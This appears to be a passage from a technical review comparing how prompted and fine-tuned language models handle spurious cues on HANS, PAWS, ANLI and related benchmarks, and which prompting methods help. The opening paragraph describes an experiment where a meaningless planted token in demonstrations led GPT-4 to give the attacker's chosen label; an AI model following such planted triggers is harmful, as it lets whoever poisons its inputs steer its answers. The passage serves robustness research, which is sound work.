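GPT-4 can be more susceptible than GPT-3.5 to a misleading cue when the cue is the only rule that fits the demonstrations. In another experiment by Wang, Chen and colleagues, all 16 demonstrations were negative reviews, but the eight containing the meaningless token "cf" were labeled "positive". GPT-4 gave the planted answer on 89% of test items with the token, against 30% for GPT-3.5. It still scored 95% on ordinary reviews, so it had learned the exception and could still do the task. When the 16 reviews were a random mix, so that some of the "positive" labels were correct, the planted answer appeared only 11% of the time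 for GPT-4 and 17% for GPT-3.5. A model that is good at finding rules in a prompt will also find bad ones, but it seems less likely to follow them when the demonstrations also suggest a sensible rule.

The comparison with HANS is also limited because a model can safely ignore a trigger like "cf", but needs to consider which words two sentences share to judge entailment. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate cues that are irrelevant to the label, such as punctuation in a review, from cues whose effect depends on the context, such as negation. Tang and colleagues left out natural language inference because in-context learning worked poorly on it, so their results don't show how readily a prompt teaches word overlap.

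### Training a model to resist a cue

With only a few examples, a model's choice between two rules depends heavily on what it learned in training. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) changed that training directly in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained small transformers from scratch to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using prompts of labelled bird images represented as vectors. The background (water or land) matched the bird in 90% of the examples but only half of the test items.

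After ordinary training, the model had memorised the task and ignored the examples, doing no better with 512 than with four. The numbers in the image vectors were then shuffled into a new order for each prompt to make the model use the examples. To make it ignore the background, it was trained to answer questions about images in which background and bird were unrelated, while the examples kept the misleading link between them.

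The table shows results on a version with an especially strong background cue. Accuracy is for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background:

| Method | 4 examples (%) | 512 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.0 | 82.0 |
| Shuffled vectors | 10.9 | 77.5 |
| Shuffled vectors and balanced questions | 61.9 | 90.2 |
| Standard classifier fitted to the examples | 6.8 | 75.7 |

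In the second row, a model that relied on four ambiguous examples followed the background and got most of the mismatched birds wrong. Balanced questions helped most with four examples, when the examples contained few or no counterexamples.

However, this protection extended only to cues like those in training. A model trained this way on the original bird images scored 0% on mismatched birds when the stronger cue appeared. Training on many different pairs of species, with different planted cues, worked better. The best such model reached 99% on mismatched items from unseen species and 92% on the original bird task, but only 2% with the strong background cue.

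Another test used MNLI, where the cue was a negation word in the hypothesis. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 84.1% with ordinary training to 87.7% with both changes. But the improved model already scored 85.8% with two examples, so it still relied mostly on its weights. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a language model would use inference demonstrations.

### Is the shortcut in the prompt or in the weights?

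To tell whether a shortcut comes from the model's weights or from the demonstrations, an experimenter has to run the same test items with no demonstrations, with balanced ones (in which the cue doesn't predict the label), and with biased ones (in which it does). The experimenter then compares accuracy on items where the cue gives the right answer with accuracy on items where it gives the wrong one. If the gap is 40 points in all three conditions, the shortcut is in the weights. If the gap is 40 points with biased demonstrations and zero in the other two conditions, the model picked up the shortcut from the demonstrations. The balanced condition is necessary because any demonstrations also show the format and the possible labels, which can change accuracy too.

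None of these studies ran all three conditions on HANS items. Wang, Chen and colleagues had no balanced prompts, but averaging the results from their two lopsided prompts gives a rough substitute. For GPT-4 on clauses after a verb, the gaps of 66 and 98 points average 82, almost the same as the 84 without demonstrations. The lopsided prompts moved the gap by about 16 points in either direction, but most of it was present without demonstrations. Tang and colleagues compared biased prompts with trigger-free ones but had no zero-shot condition, though this omission matters less when the trigger is meaningless. Si, Friedman and colleagues compared ambiguous prompts with ones that partly separated the rules, also without a zero-shot condition.

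*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) comes close to testing this on an older model with 530 billion parameters. It reports that the model strongly preferred one label on HANS before seeing any demonstrations, and relied on word overlap by default. Two demonstrations reduced the preference. Making both of them entailment examples raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73%, another case in which a lopsided prompt helped by offsetting an existing bias. The demonstrations came from HANS itself. Adding more of them raised accuracy when they could share a template with the test item, but usually lowered it when they came only from other templates, so the model was evidently learning something specific to the templates.

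A low HANS score doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut, though. He's talk reports that RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on MNLI, got 56.2% of the non-entailment items in HANS right, but 93.6% of natural MNLI items with high overlap and the same kind of label. Unfamiliar sentence constructions may therefore explain many HANS errors.

More recent work also finds shortcuts that come from training. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) concludes, mainly from inference tasks, that few-shot prompting isn't enough to prevent them. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model extracted information from medical records and often wrongly inferred drug use when a patient drank alcohol. It made this error in 66.2% of such cases without demonstrations and 45.5% with up to eight. The demonstrations weakened a shortcut the model already had, but most of the errors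 remained.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) attributes another shortcut to training data in which certain sentence structures go with certain topics. It calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because their training data is unknown, and it did not test reasoning models. Qiu and colleagues' 2026 experiment with edited sentences is still the best recent evidence on demonstrations themselves. Nobody seems to have repeated the *DecodingTrust* test with HANS cues on models as new as the ones they used.

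## Does prompting transfer better than training on the same dataset?

Prompting a model with examples from a dataset does not generally transfer better than fine-tuning it on them. In the best-known comparison, from 2022, prompted GPT-3 lost far less accuracy on HANS and PAWS than fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa did, but GPT-3 was hundreds of times larger. When other researchers compared the two methods using the same models and number of examples, fine-tuning did about as well as prompting on HANS, or better. Their experiment gave no usable result on PAWS, where GPT-3's advantage was greatest.

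### GPT-3 against BERT and RoBERTa

Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 16 demonstrations from MNLI or QQP. They compared it with BERT and RoBERTa-large, which have about 350 million parameters each, after fine-tuning on the MNLI or QQP training data:

| Source → test | Model | Source accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI → HANS | BERT, fine-tuned | 86.2 | 71.4 | 14.8 |
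| MNLI → HANS | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 89.1 | 77.1 | 12.0 |
| MNLI → HANS | GPT-3, prompted | 77.6 | 75.3 | 2.3 |
| QQP → PAWS | BERT, fine-tuned | 91.3 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| QQP → PAWS | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 89.0 | 39.5 | 49.5 |
| QQP → PAWS | GPT-3, prompted | 83.5 | 73.7 | 9.8 |

Si and colleagues conclude that prompting GPT-3 is more robust than fine-tuning smaller models. GPT-3's score drops less than RoBERTa's from MNLI to HANS, but RoBERTa still scores almost two points higher on HANS. Its drop is larger only because it started from a much higher score on MNLI. The change from three labels in MNLI to two in HANS also makes GPT-3's drop look too small. If guessing counts as 0, GPT-3 falls from 66 to 51 and RoBERTa from 84 to 54, so GPT-3's drop is about half of RoBERTa's instead of a fifth.

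GPT-3's advantage over RoBERTa on PAWS is much harder to dismiss, at 34 points. If RoBERTa identified nearly all the true paraphrases, it must also have labelled almost nine in ten of the other pairs as paraphrases. Still, GPT-3's accuracy of 73.7% is only about five points higher than it would get by always answering no.

GPT-3 also lost fewer points than a smaller RoBERTa (123 million parameters) in three other tests. When test items were reworded to mislead models, RoBERTa lost 40 points and GPT-3 lost 15. When experts made small edits that changed the right answer, RoBERTa lost 15 points and GPT-3 lost 5.5. On the reading-comprehension datasets in MRQA, RoBERTa lost 19.5 points and GPT-3 lost 2.6.

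Mosbach and colleagues accept the result for these models but argue that it can't show which method is better. GPT-3 has about 500 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large, and it was given 16 examples, while RoBERTa-large was trained on the full training set. Either difference could have produced the gap.

### The same models, prompted and fine-tuned

To remove those differences, Mosbach and colleagues prompted and fine-tuned the same seven OPT models, which range from 125 million to 30 billion parameters and share the same pre-training data. Both methods used 16 examples from either RTE or MNLI without its neutral items, and the researchers repeated each test with ten different samples. They tested the models on the part of HANS in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order. A separate experiment used examples from QQP and tested on the QQP version of PAWS.

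The fine-tuning stayed close to prompting. During training, the model read a sentence pair followed by a question mark and learned to give more probability to "Yes" or "No" as the next word. With both methods, the model's answer was whichever of the two words had the higher probability.

The table shows how many points higher the fine-tuned model scored on HANS, on average:

| Model size (parameters) | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
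|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 0 |
| 350 million | 1 | 0 |
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 1 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

For the smallest models, the differences are near zero, but both methods almost certainly scored about 50% on HANS, which a model gets by always giving the same answer. With RTE demonstrations, all the prompted models up to 6.7 billion parameters had the same average score, to the nearest point. If that score was 50%, the 13-billion-parameter model scored about 64% after fine-tuning and 53% with a prompt, and the 30-billion-parameter model scored about 59% and 61%. Fine-tuning's biggest leads are therefore over prompted models that scored close to chance, and the two methods score about the same at 30 billion parameters partly because fine-tuning did worse than at 13 billion.

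The largest model's MNLI average does not show how much its runs differed. With MNLI demonstrations, the model scored 71.4% on MNLI itself, but only four of the ten samples of demonstrations led to good accuracy on HANS. For this model, the choice of the 16 demonstrations mattered more than whether it was prompted or fine-tuned.

Comparisons of OPT models can support either side of the dispute, depending on which model sizes are compared. The prompted 30-billion-parameter model scored higher on HANS than the fine-tuned 350-million-parameter model, by nine points with RTE examples and seven with MNLI examples. But the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model beat the same prompted model by three points with RTE examples and four with MNLI examples.

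Mosbach and colleagues repeated the RTE experiment with Pythia, another family of open models. Fine-tuning scored zero to eight points higher than prompting, but the largest Pythia model has only 12 billion parameters. Neither the OPT nor the Pythia results cover models as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Between 13 and 30 billion parameters, OPT's HANS score with RTE examples rose seven or eight points with prompting and fell about five with fine-tuning. If that continued, prompting would be well ahead at 175 billion, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

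Large fine-tuned models can still do badly on HANS, as the 31-point loss that Boglioni and colleagues found for OLMo2 shows.

In the QQP experiment, most prompted models scored below the majority-class baseline on QQP itself, and only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned runs beat it. The matched comparison therefore can't explain the 34-point difference between GPT-3 and RoBERTa on PAWS. Model size probably accounts for some of it, since the fine-tuned T5-11B that Gupta and colleagues tested scored 51% on PAWS, about 11 points above RoBERTa but still 23 points below GPT-3.

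### Which checkpoint to count

Fine-tuning produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The researcher has to pick one to report, and the choice can change the result. Here is an invented run:

| Training step | Accuracy on RTE (%) | Accuracy on HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 66 | 51 |
| 50 | 70 | 55 |
| 75 | 69 | 72 |
| 100 | 69 | 60 |

Picking the checkpoint with the best RTE accuracy gives 55% on HANS, and picking the last one gives 60%. Picking by HANS accuracy gives 72%, but this uses the test labels. Accuracy in real runs can vary about as much. Mosbach and colleagues show runs where HANS accuracy changes dramatically after 75 steps.

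Picking checkpoints by accuracy on the source dataset gave good HANS results only for the largest models, while picking them by accuracy on HANS gave good results for smaller models too. With this second method, seven of the ten RTE runs at 2.7 billion parameters scored at least as high on HANS as on RTE. These results support the paper's claim that fine-tuned models *can* generalise to a challenge set, because they show that good checkpoints exist, but they don't show that someone without HANS labels would find them.

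The table of fine-tuning's leads uses checkpoints chosen by source accuracy, so the comparison is fair in this respect. But Mosbach and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning beats prompting on HANS for the 30-billion-parameter model, and the table shows no such lead. That conclusion presumably relies on checkpoints chosen by HANS accuracy. A prompted model has no checkpoints, so a fair comparison would also let the experimenter pick the best of the ten samples of demonstrations by HANS accuracy. With MNLI examples, the experimenter would pick one of the four good runs.

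Picking a checkpoint this way doesn't take much data. As a 13-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on 128 examples, its accuracy on 50 random HANS items had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy on all HANS items. However, someone with 50 labelled items from the test dataset could also use them as demonstrations or train on them. The choice would then no longer be between prompting with examples from another dataset and training on those examples.

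### Training on thousands of examples

One of fine-tuning's main advantages is that it can use far more examples than prompting, and matching the number of examples removes that advantage. OPT can process only 2,048 tokens at once, and 32 RTE examples already exceed that, though newer models accept much longer prompts. When Mosbach and colleagues increased the number of training examples from 16 to 128, the larger models improved on both the source dataset and HANS, while the smallest models improved only on the source dataset.

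*Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared prompting and fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, using at most seven demonstrations for prompting and 2,000 to 6,000 examples for fine-tuning. After training on PAWS, the model did consistently better than the prompted version on QQP and on STS-B, a dataset of sentence pairs rated for similarity. After training on MNLI, it did better on RTE and on GPTNLI, another inference dataset. In sentiment analysis the two methods were about equal. On tasks that required writing, such as summarisation, the fine-tuned model did worse on new datasets. Yang and colleagues suggest that classification transfers more easily because the possible answers stay the same.

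In the paraphrase result, the model was trained on the challenge set, PAWS, and tested on ordinary questions, which is the reverse of the usual test. Training on PAWS can't teach a model that shared words mean a paraphrase. But learning PAWS takes a lot of data. Accuracy on it was 81.6% after 2,000 examples and 93.2% after 4,000, so a handful of demonstrations may be too few to teach a model of this size to judge scrambled sentences.

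Fine-tuned models often perform almost as well when only the kind of text changes, as on the 14 dataset pairs that Gupta and colleagues set aside. In BOSS, T5-large trained on MNLI beat the prompted OpenAI models on WANLI but lost to them on ANLI, which was designed to be hard for models trained on MNLI.

Another result also favours fine-tuning, but it compares very different models. Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, built INLI, an inference dataset that separates explicit entailments from implied ones. In one item, Diane asks Sophie if she would like to go to a party, and Sophie says she is too tired. "Sophie claims to be too tired" is explicit, while "Sophie would prefer not to attend the party this evening" is implied. Google's Gemini-Pro turned four older datasets about conversations and social norms into INLI's premises and hypotheses.

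T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) was fine-tuned on three of the four datasets in INLI and scored 85.1% on items from the fourth, NormBank. Havaldar and colleagues report that GPT-4 and Claude 3 scored lower on those items, even though their prompts included examples from all four datasets. On INLI as a whole, GPT-4 scored 75.3% and Claude 3 Sonnet 68.6%.

The prompts contained only eight examples, though, while the three training datasets together have about 30,000 pairs. Gemini-Pro also wrote the hypotheses for all four datasets by the same procedure, so T5-XXL had trained on thousands of sentences in the style of the test items. Separating implied from explicit entailment is a new labelling rule, and eight examples can hardly convey it.

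The same experiments show that it mattered what T5-XXL trained on. For NormBank and SocialChem, both about social situations, we can calculate the equivalent of the demonstration loss, with training examples in place of demonstrations:

| Training data | Accuracy on NormBank (%) | Accuracy on SocialChem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| The other of these two | 85.0 | 79.5 |
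| All three other datasets | 85.1 | 80.4 |

Training on a neighbouring dataset lowered the score by 6.7 points on NormBank and 11.8 on SocialChem. Adding about 20,000 pairs from the two conversation datasets recovered less than a point on either. A model trained only on the conversation datasets scored 69.5% on NormBank and SocialChem together, so the result depends heavily on including one closely related dataset.

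Fine-tuning can also teach a labelling rule that doesn't fit the new dataset. After training on SNLI, T5-XXL recognised 94% of INLI's explicit entailments but only 50% of its implied ones. Training on ANLI, which has more implied entailments, raised the 50% to 71%.

### Prompts learned by training

Some methods between prompting and fine-tuning leave the model's weights unchanged but use training to find a prompt. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, used "soft prompts", which consist of vectors instead of words. Training adjusts only these vectors, which go in front of the input. For the largest T5 model, a prompt of 100 vectors contains about 410,000 numbers, compared with 11 billion in the model.

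They trained on either QQP or MRPC and tested on the other. The ± figures are standard deviations between training runs:

| Source → test | Measure | Soft prompt | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP → MRPC | Accuracy (%) | 76.3 ± 0.1 | 73.1 ± 0.9 |
| QQP → MRPC | F1 | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 81.2 ± 2.1 |
| MRPC → QQP | Accuracy (%) | 75.4 ± 0.8 | 74.9 ± 1.3 |
| MRPC → QQP | F1 | 69.7 ± 0.3 | 70.9 ± 1.2 |

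The soft prompt clearly does better than full fine-tuning when trained on QQP and tested on MRPC. But always answering yes on MRPC would give an accuracy of about 67% and an F1 of about 80, not far below the results for full fine-tuning. From MRPC to QQP, the difference is too small to matter, and one method has the higher accuracy while the other has the higher F1.

Lester and colleagues suggest that a frozen model can't overwrite its general knowledge of language, so it is less likely to memorise superficial cues from the training data. They didn't test this on HANS or PAWS, and their question-answering results support it only weakly. After training on SQuAD, soft prompts did better than fine-tuning on four of six new datasets. The gain was 12.5 points on TextbookQA, where both methods also varied most between runs, but the differences on the other five datasets average almost zero.

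Mosbach and colleagues provide some evidence against the explanation that soft prompts transfer better simply because they change fewer numbers. They also tried LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. From RTE to HANS, its results were very similar to those of training every weight. The advantage of soft prompts may therefore also depend on the datasets or on the method itself.

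AutoPrompt searches for a prompt made of real words. It starts with placeholder words next to the input and repeatedly replaces them with words that make the correct label more probable. The resulting prompts rarely make sense to a reader. For example, it found the phrase "supporters studied politicians musician turned" for getting a person's profession from BERT.

Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, tested whether such prompts carry over between MNLI and CommitmentBank (CB), a small inference dataset of short texts. They also fine-tuned the same model, RoBERTa-large, using a handwritten prompt. Both methods had 200 training examples:

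| Method | Training data | Accuracy on CB (%) | Accuracy on MNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | CB | 68.3 | 36.1 |
| AutoPrompt | MNLI | 42.9 | 37.7 |
| Fine-tuning | CB | 95.1 | 43.4 |
| Fine-tuning | MNLI | 43.8 | 65.5 |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that AutoPrompt generalises poorly across inference datasets, which is true, but fine-tuning lost even more. On CB, using MNLI examples instead of CB examples cost AutoPrompt 25 points and fine-tuning 51. On MNLI, the losses from using CB examples were 2 and 22 points. AutoPrompt's small loss on MNLI means little, because its accuracy there was close to the 33% expected from guessing even with MNLI's own examples. (The published table also lists a 12% fall for AutoPrompt from MNLI to CB, although its accuracy actually rises.)

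These losses are much larger than the near-zero demonstration losses on ANLI and WANLI. Ishibashi and colleagues think differences in text and annotation guidelines between CB and MNLI may be responsible. AutoPrompt also seems to fit its prompts very closely to the training data. Shuffling its chosen words lowered its accuracy on CB from 68.3% to 54.2%, while shuffling the handwritten prompt lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by only about two points.

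### Controlled comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Two more recent studies used invented material that the models could not have seen before. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash new facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", either by training it on them or by putting all or a large part of the training set in the prompt. They then tested whether the model could draw simple conclusions, such as that glon are less dangerous than femp.

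Prompting generally transferred better than fine-tuning. On one set of facts about fictional celebrities, the prompted model almost always answered correctly when asked to reverse a statement, while the fine-tuned model almost never did. Fine-tuning caught up when Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw conclusions from the facts in its prompt and added those conclusions to the training data.

This is strong evidence that models use facts more flexibly when the facts are in the prompt. It is less relevant to transfer between datasets, because an MNLI example about a dog contains no fact that a model needs to answer a HANS item about a lawyer. The MNLI examples have to convey the task, which the model can often do already.

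The artificial-grammar experiments by Ghosh and colleagues are closer to a change of dataset. They gave 18 open models the same example strings either as training data or in the prompt, and compared each method at its best setting. Each incorrect test string had a single error, and guessing would score 50%. Fine-tuning usually did better on the original grammar. Every model exceeded 99% after fine-tuning on enough examples, while prompting with up to 32 examples gave model-family averages of 59% to 78%.

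Prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well on grammars with changed rules. Fine-tuning had the larger drop only because it had learned the original grammar better. RoBERTa and GPT-3 showed the same pattern on HANS, but this comparison used the same models for both methods.

Ghosh and colleagues also repeated the comparison with MNLI, where fine-tuning generalised better to new data, as Mosbach and colleagues had found. Ghosh and colleagues trust this result less because they found signs that the models had already been trained on MNLI. They tested only models with up to 13 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, which leaves out the kind of model most people now prompt.

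## Which prompting methods reduce the loss?

Prompting a model to argue for every possible label before it answers raises accuracy on most challenge sets by a few points. It often lowers accuracy on the source dataset, so the gap between the two shrinks by more than challenge-set accuracy rises. For GPT-4o on PAWS, choosing demonstrations that resemble each test item works slightly better, but it does little for natural language inference. Models that reason by default may gain less from either method.

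### An explanation with every demonstration

An ordinary demonstration shows which answer is right but not why. He and colleagues added the reasons, in a method they call X-ICL:

1. A person explains one example of each label, which means three short explanations for inference and two for paraphrases.
2. A language model follows this pattern to explain each of the eight demonstrations, given its correct label.
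3. The prompt gives the input, explanation and label of each demonstration. For the test item, the model writes an explanation first and then a label.

Averaged over all the datasets tested, including SNLI and QQP, X-ICL raised the accuracy of the five models by 3 to 7 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained most on PISP, going from 51.2% to 75.5%. The misleading cue in PISP is in the hypothesis, so a model that has to discuss the premise in its explanation may be less likely to rely on it. X-ICL did little harm to accuracy on the source datasets. Four of the five models improved on SNLI, and the largest drop on QQP was about three points.

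The explanations have to match their examples. When He and colleagues swapped explanations between examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than with no explanations, so extra text alone doesn't help. Human-written explanations worked less well than ones GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote, and they lowered the average score of three models. Models that saw the human-written explanations tended to repeat the input. For example, given the premise "None of them supported her" and the hypothesis "One of them supported her", one model explained that if none of them supported her, then one of them did not.

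Skipping the first step left GPT-3.5 Turbo without a pattern to follow, and it wrote longer explanations. With these, four of the five models did worse on average than with plain demonstrations. In a follow-up test of three models, asking for shorter explanations was enough to make all three do better than with human-written ones.

### An argument for every label

In X-ICL, the model largely commits to an answer when it writes its explanation, so after arguing for entailment it is unlikely to choose another label. Honda and Oka designed X²-ICL to delay that choice. GPT-4o explains each demonstration once for every label, as if that label were correct, so eight natural language inference demonstrations get 24 explanations. The prompt shows each demonstration's explanations followed by its correct label, and includes an instruction to pick the label with the most valid reasoning. For the test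 item, the model writes one argument per label before it answers.

If *r*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the explanation for label ℓ and there are *L* labels, the two methods model these probabilities:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{X-ICL:}\quad & p(y, r_y \mid x) = p(y \mid r_y, x)\; p(r_y \mid x)\\
\text{X}^2\text{-ICL:}\quad & p(y, r_1,\dots,r_L \mid x) = p(y \mid r_1,\dots,r_L, x)\; p(r_1,\dots,r_L \mid x)
\end{aligned}
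$$

One test item from the first round of ANLI has a passage about an album by the band Cage the Elephant. Critics liked the album, and Jay Joyce produced it. The hypothesis is that the band got good reviews thanks to Joyce's work. With X-ICL, GPT-4o wrote that the passage supported this and answered entailment. With X²-ICL, it made three arguments, paraphrased here:

| Label | GPT-4o's argument |
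|---|---|
| Entailment | The reviews were good and Joyce was the producer, so Joyce's work contributed |
| Neutral | The passage doesn't link the reviews to Joyce, so there may be other reasons for them |
| Contradiction | Nothing in the passage conflicts with the hypothesis |

It then chose neutral, which is correct.

The model answered 42 items differently under X-ICL and X²-ICL. On 24 of these, it answered neutral with X-ICL and chose another label with X²-ICL, while the reverse happened on only 14. X²-ICL therefore does not simply make the model more cautious.

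Some of the new errors come from outside knowledge. For a passage about a 1962 film, GPT-4o used outside information about the director's earlier career to reject a claim that the passage leaves open. Other errors are debatable. Oksa is a village of about 890 people, and ANLI labels the claim "The population of Oksa is large" a contradiction. GPT-4o answered neutral on the grounds that "large" is subjective.

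### What the explanations gain and cost

Each cell below gives the change in accuracy, in points, from plain demonstrations to X-ICL and then to X²-ICL. The second column averages HANS, NAN, PISP and the stress tests, and the third averages the three rounds of ANLI.

| Model | SNLI | Four challenge sets | ANLI | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.0 / −0.7 | +1.8 / +3.4 | +3.7 / +6.5 | −0.9 / −4.8 | −1.4 / +5.7 |
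| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −4.1 / −7.1 | −0.1 / +0.9 | +0.3 / +2.3 | −0.8 / −2.4 | −0.6 / +4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −2.5 / −3.2 | +2.4 / +6.7 | +4.8 / +5.9 | +1.8 / +0.5 | −1.9 / +8.3 |
| Phi-4 | +4.6 / −5.0 | +3.9 / +4.9 | +1.5 / +3.4 | −0.5 / −10.4 | −1.3 / +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | +3.7 / +6.6 | +3.6 / +5.2 | +2.4 / +3.5 | +2.4 / −0.1 | −2.0 / −6.6 |

The gains on inference are fairly consistent. On the second round of ANLI, GPT-4o goes from 61.05% to 63.87% with X-ICL and 67.61% with X²-ICL. On HANS, Gemini 2.0 Flash rises from 73.05% to 85.40% with X²-ICL. The gains on ANLI probably come from writing out the arguments, which seems to help with difficult items whatever the source of the demonstrations. Better transfer probably isn't the reason, since borrowed demonstrations barely lowered the scores of the models in BOSS on ANLI.

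X-ICL slightly lowers the PAWS scores of all five models, although it raised the scores of all five older models that He and colleagues tested. X²-ICL raises the scores of four of the five, but only Phi-4, at 75.90%, does clearly better than always answering "no". GPT-4o's 70.85% is less than two points above that baseline, and both Gemini models remain at or below about 70%.

X²-ICL reduces GPT-4o's drop from QQP to PAWS from 18.5 points to 8.0, but nearly half of that improvement comes from a lower score on QQP. Phi-4's drop disappears, but more of the change comes from the loss on QQP than from the gain on PAWS. A stricter idea of what counts as a paraphrase would lower scores on QQP and raise them on PAWS, and the demonstrations may encourage one. When arguing that the Sheldon Cooper questions are not paraphrases, GPT-4o claimed that one is about whether something is possible and the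 other is about how to do it. QQP labels them as paraphrases anyway. Another demonstration treats "Why can't some people think for themselves?" and "Why don't people think for themselves?" as non-paraphrases because of a similarly minor distinction.

DeepSeek-R1-8B's score on PAWS instead falls from 48.55% to 41.95%. If it recognises 90% of the true paraphrases, it now labels about 80% of the other pairs as paraphrases, up from 70%. It may be able to generate an argument for "yes" but not identify the flaws in that argument.

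Honda and Oka suggest that machine-written explanations don't quite follow the pattern of the original labels, which would hurt performance most on the source dataset. Disputed labels could also contribute, because SNLI's labels often follow the obvious reading, and a model that has just argued for all three labels may choose a less obvious one. Honda and Oka propose using X²-ICL only for some inputs, but a user would need a way to identify them.

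The method is also slower and more expensive. On SNLI, GPT-4o took 0.38 seconds per item with plain demonstrations, 0.79 with X-ICL and 1.83 with X²-ICL. The price per item rose from 0.09 to 0.17 to 0.43 US cents.

### Does thinking step by step do the same job?

To find out which part of the method matters, Honda and Oka tried several simpler prompts on ANLI with GPT-4o:

| Prompt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
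|---|---|---|---|
| Plain demonstrations | 70.67 | 61.05 | 61.58 |
| Plain, with arbitrary symbols as labels and a key to them | 70.10 | 57.93 | 57.83 |
| Plain, plus "Let's think step by step" | 74.90 | 65.55 | 65.99 |
| Plain, plus a request to reason about every label | 74.42 | 65.55 | 65.66 |
| X-ICL | 75.58 | 63.87 | 65.07 |
| X-ICL, plus an instruction listing the labels | 74.52 | 64.33 | 65.39 |
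| X-ICL, combining three sampled answers | 75.96 | 65.62 | 65.53 |
| X²-ICL | 77.40 | 67.61 | 67.70 |

Asking GPT-4o to think step by step worked as well as X-ICL, even with no explanations in the demonstrations, and produced about two thirds of X²-ICL's average gain. X²-ICL still led by about two points in every round, though each lead was less than twice its standard error.

When Honda and Oka asked GPT-4o to consider each label without showing it how, it often gave generic step-by-step reasoning instead. They conclude that the model needs demonstrations to learn the structure. A newer model might follow the instruction without demonstrations, which would make the 24 prepared explanations unnecessary.

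X-ICL presumably helps little when a model already reasons before answering. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that, in mathematics, worked solutions in the prompt were generally no better than an instruction to reason step by step for strong open models such as Qwen2.5. Replacing half the text of the solutions with "XXX" made little difference to the largest model. The worked solutions did help older models such as Llama 2 7B. Some of the apparent advantage of examples had come from the scoring program, which took the last number in the output and could miss an answer written elsewhere.

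Reasoning helps more with some kinds of text than others. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), extended thinking raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy on practice questions by 3.9 points in logical reasoning and 0.2 in reading comprehension. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) is closer to HANS and PAWS because it tests whether models follow sentence structure when the meaning is implausible. At one high level of complexity, thinking raised Claude's accuracy on easy questions by 48.9 points for implausible sentences and 13.7 for plausible ones. Models still answered only about 60% of the hard questions about very complex sentences correctly.

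X²-ICL still improved the performance of DeepSeek-R1-8B, which imitates a reasoning model, on most inference datasets. But DeepSeek-R1-8B is too weak to show whether X²-ICL would help a strong reasoning model, and nobody seems to have tried it on one.

### Choosing demonstrations for each test item

One can also search a large labelled dataset for eight demonstrations that suit the test item, instead of explaining eight random ones. Choosing the most similar examples can fail because they may all be similar in the same way. *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Gardner and Singh, 2023) illustrates this with the request "Add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow". The two most similar examples are both about meeting Jim tomorrow, and neither shows how to look up a manager, but a less similar one about Doug and his boss does.

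Their method, Set-BSR, scores a whole set of demonstrations *Z* by how well it covers the test item *x*:

$$\text{coverage}(x, Z) = \sum_{i} w_i \, \max_{z \in Z}\, \max_{j}\; \mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{z}_j$$

Here **x**<sub>i</sub> is the contextual vector of the test item's *i*-th token, **z**<sub>j</sub> is that of a candidate's *j*-th token, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is the test token's weight. Only each test token's best match in the set counts, so a second example about Jim adds almost nothing. The algorithm repeatedly adds the example that raises coverage most. When no example raises it further, the algorithm starts a new round of coverage, and it stops once it has enough demonstrations.

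Honda and Oka let Set-BSR choose from up to 44,000 labelled examples. It did well on paraphrases:

| Method | GPT-4o, QQP | GPT-4o, PAWS | Phi-4, QQP | Phi-4, PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain demonstrations | 83.65 | 65.15 | 81.10 | 69.45 |
| X-ICL | 82.75 | 63.80 | 80.60 | 68.20 |
| X²-ICL | 78.85 | 70.85 | 70.75 | 75.90 |
| Set-BSR | 85.20 | 72.25 | 78.00 | 75.07 |

Set-BSR improved GPT-4o's scores on both PAWS and QQP. With Phi-4, it came within a point of X²-ICL on PAWS and lost three points on QQP, compared with ten for X²-ICL. Honda and Oka conclude that varied reasoning helps robustness much more than varied demonstrations do, but these results don't support that conclusion for paraphrase detection.

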